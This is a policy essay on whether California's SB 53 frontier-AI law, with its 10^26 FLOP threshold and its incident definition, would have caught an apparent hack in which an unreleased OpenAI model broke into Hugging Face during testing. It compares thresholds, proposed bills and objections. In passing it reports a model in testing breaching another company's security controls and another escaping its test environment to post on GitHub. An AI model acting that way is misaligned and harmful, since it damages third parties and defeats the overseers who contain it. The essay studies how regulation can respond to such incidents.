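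The incident definition is therefore the only established reason there was no report, and lowering the compute threshold alone would not have changed that. Widening the definition would have led to a report only if at least one of the models was above 10^26. New York and Illinois copied California's definition word for word, so their laws have the same gap.

A report might not have told the state much anyway. Arnold and Llerena point out that these laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. California Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI in November over its lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). But prosecutors can only sue over an incident they know about, and they learned of this one because Hugging Face caught the intruders and OpenAI then came forward.

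### The November review

OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, was the first large developer to ask for changes to SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

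OpenAI's definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it leaves out a good deal. It doesn't seem to cover a model that escapes without exposing anyone else's secrets, though the state would probably want to know about such an escape. The day before disclosing the attack, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

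Governor Gavin Newsom asked for something broader. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on four possible changes:

- Independent inspectors who work inside the large developers' laboratories
- Independent checks of the safety plans and risk assessments that developers file
- A "kill switch" for frontier models
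- A definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents"

The governor's office summarised the agency's answer in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models during training as well as before release. Its proposals would also expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

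Neither the order nor the summary mentions the 10^26 threshold. The summary refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies" and independent oversight of "powerful AI models". Taken literally, the baseline standards would need no threshold, but the oversight would, and the summary doesn't give one. A recommendation to report more kinds of incident is also less useful if the most worrying models can stay below the 10^26 threshold.

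Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said on 19 November that he would work with legislators from January to put the recommendations into effect, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would rewrite SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10^25. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the bill as SB 53 with inspectors inside the companies and real enforcement. The bill would also change the rules on critical safety incidents, so it addresses both conditions that may have kept the law from covering the hack.

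### What the Department of Technology has to consider

A separate review deals directly with the threshold. The California Department of Technology must send the legislature the first of its yearly reports on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. The stated aim is that "frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and weigh these criteria:

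| Criterion | How a compute threshold does | How a capability test does |
|---|---|---|
| Early certainty: can a developer tell before training or release whether the rule covers it? | Well, because developers plan compute in advance | Poorly, because there is no model to test yet |
| Simplicity | Fairly well, apart from disputes over what to count | Well only if the law names the tests and the pass mark |
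| Verification by outsiders | Poorly, without the developer's records | Well for released models, poorly for internal ones |
| Consistency with international standards and federal law | The EU uses 10^25, and no federal figure is in force | The federal hacking threshold is secret |

The criteria favour a number that developers can look up in advance, and none of them directly addresses how well a definition tracks danger. Only the general aim of covering the frontier counts against such a number. The department must also adopt any suitable definition in a federal law or regulation, but none currently exists. The EU's 10^25 threshold is foreign law rather than an international standard, though companies that sell models in Europe already have to measure their training compute against it.

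The department said it would review only public comments received before 1 June 2026, so none of them could discuss the Hugging Face hack. The department can still use later evidence itself, since the law requires it to assess recent developments.

### What Anthropic disclosed on 4 December

On 4 December, four weeks before the department's deadline, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. This is the most relevant evidence, and it led Nesov to cut his estimate for the Opus 4 series. McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts FLOP.

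How McCandlish counted compute matters because SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. McCandlish may have counted only pretraining, which nobody outside Anthropic can rule out. In that case, a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be below 10^26 by McCandlish's count, but its total under the law would be 1.1 × 10^26.

Even so, the statement implies that some of the best models of 2026 were not "frontier models" in California, unless Anthropic left out a large part of the compute. SB 53 therefore doesn't require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one of them, or to tell the state if one causes a critical safety incident. The threshold is now too high to serve the law's own aim.

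The statement doesn't show that Anthropic is outside the law, because "most" allows for some models above 10^26, and a single one makes its developer a frontier developer. The statement also doesn't identify the exempt models or provide evidence about the compute used for OpenAI's models. It doesn't prove that a threshold of 10^25 would be low enough, because a model trained with "less than 10^26" could also be below 10^25. Nesov's revised figures would put the Opus 4 models well above 10^25, but those figures are partly based on the statement.

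Anthropic also has an interest in the statement because it strengthens the case for the 10^25 FLOP threshold that the company has proposed for large developers since June 2026. But that threshold would put more of Anthropic's own models under the law, which is a reason to take the disclosure seriously.

### Trying the remedies on three models

Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in revenue releases one of the best models of its day after training it with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer is also training a stronger model that only its employees can use. That training run has used 8 × 10^25 FLOP so far, out of a planned 3 × 10^26. A start-up with $20 million in revenue fine-tunes an open-weight model that was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The fine-tuning uses another 10^23 FLOP and makes the model much better at hacking.

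| The rule covers | Efficient frontier model | Start-up's fine-tune | Unreleased internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 FLOP (SB 53) | No | No | Unclear until it passes 10^26 |
| Large developers' models above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
| Models that match a reference model at hacking | Yes, if it scores high enough | Yes, if it scores high enough | Only after someone tests it |
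| All models of developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large developers' models above 10^25, and any other model that matches the reference | Yes | Yes, if it scores high enough | Yes |

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26. But a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than that amount, so an accident when training has reached 8 × 10^25 might not involve a frontier model. Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 removes this doubt for nearly all of the internal model's run, because the model passes it after a thirtieth of its planned training.

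Anthropic's proposal is also the smallest change. It keeps a number that developers can work out in advance, and it would bring California's rule closer to the EU's. Its main disadvantage is that the threshold will need changing again. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model as capable as one trained today with 6 × 10^25 operations could be trained with fewer than 10^25 within two years.

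A rule based on the developer doesn't go out of date in this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule, with its $1 billion spending threshold, covers the company and therefore all its models, finished or not. It also suits the Hugging Face case, where the failures were in how a company secured and monitored a test. Arnold and Llerena don't propose a spending threshold, but they make the related argument that transparency laws should focus less on release and more on models the public can't use. Developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, often with fewer safeguards.

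Other proposals set different thresholds. A Michigan bill covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A developer that spends $300 million would fall under the Michigan bill but not under Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule. A California ballot proposal that the Legislative Analyst’s Office (2026) reviewed in January would create a commission to regulate companies that do substantial AI research in the state and meet certain scale thresholds.

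Spending seems better than revenue for this purpose. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet may have almost no revenue, but it can't train a frontier model without spending money. Outsiders can read a listed company's total spending in its audited accounts, and these companies now include Anthropic, which went public in November. Outsiders may still have trouble separating AI research from the rest of the budget at a company like Google.

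Only a capability test would catch the start-up's fine-tuned model. But if duties begin when a model does well on a test, developers have an incentive not to run it. Arnold and Llerena warn of the same incentive when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment that has no minimum standard. A capability rule for internal models would therefore need a schedule of compulsory tests, and a compute or spending threshold could determine which developers have to run them.

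### Four objections

The usual objection to a wider law is its cost to small firms. Many start-ups could raise the roughly $7 million that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost at 2024 prices, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone would cover companies that can't afford a compliance department. Limiting the law to large developers would solve most of this problem, but it would also exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

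The right trade-off depends on the duty. A two-paragraph incident report takes very little work, so there is a good case for asking almost anyone whose model breaks into another company for one. Permanent inspectors are expensive and should be assigned only to the largest developers. Arnold and Llerena would reduce the burden further by letting companies send a brief notice first and the details after they have dealt with the problem. Companies would cover less urgent matters in periodic reports.

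Another objection to capability tests is that they are vague. A start-up can't plan around a duty that applies to any model "as capable as the leading models" at hacking. Naming a benchmark, a reference model and a margin would solve much of this problem, but the state would have to keep updating them, and currently only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited power to refine the reporting rules themselves, and agencies would need similar power to update a capability test.

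Critics also complain that the large companies are writing the rules for their own benefit. The MisAnthropic Statement, an open letter that Hashim and colleagues quote, accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Mowshowitz replies that bills like AB 1 put meaningful restrictions only on frontier laboratories, which would be worse off as a result. This answers the charge well for the 10^25 threshold, which would exempt small competitors and cover more of Anthropic's models, but less well where companies help to draft the details. For example, OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers the already well-known attack but apparently not the escape to GitHub.

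Companies and their critics also overlap. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists 13 writers, including Marta Ziosi and the lead writer, Scott Singer. One of the 13 has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for developer-based rules and advised on the report, now works at OpenAI. These ties are a reason for the state's own staff to check the thresholds, though they don't make the writers' arguments wrong.

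Finally, some people defend the law's narrow scope. In an article written before the hack, Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than imposing technical requirements or approval before release, which leaves room for experiments and bases rules on demonstrated risks. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services says the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Too many minor reports could make the important ones harder to notice. Reason Foundation already worries that the quarterly risk summaries required of large developers could become a formality.

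The defence is persuasive about a duty to disclose but not about the present thresholds. A disclosure law is valuable because the state learns things it otherwise would not, but SB 53 required no disclosure in its first serious test. Reason Foundation also accepts that the capability reached at a fixed compute threshold changes over time. It cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, which is slower than most estimates for language models. Even at that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Newsom signed the law in September 2025 would have taken only about 5 × 10^25 by December 2026.

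Newsom had made a similar criticism in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill that OpenAI opposed. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed a law with a threshold of 10^26. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because it gave the state several ways to act.

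The Carnegie report, published eight days before the state's recommendations, calls SB 53 a first step and treats which companies it should cover as one of the main choices still open. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, and the government is supposed to verify their claims. The report argues that acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm, so California should use the law to collect evidence for later rules. That is a sensible reason to start with light duties and to apply them widely, since the state learns nothing from models or incidents that the law leaves out.
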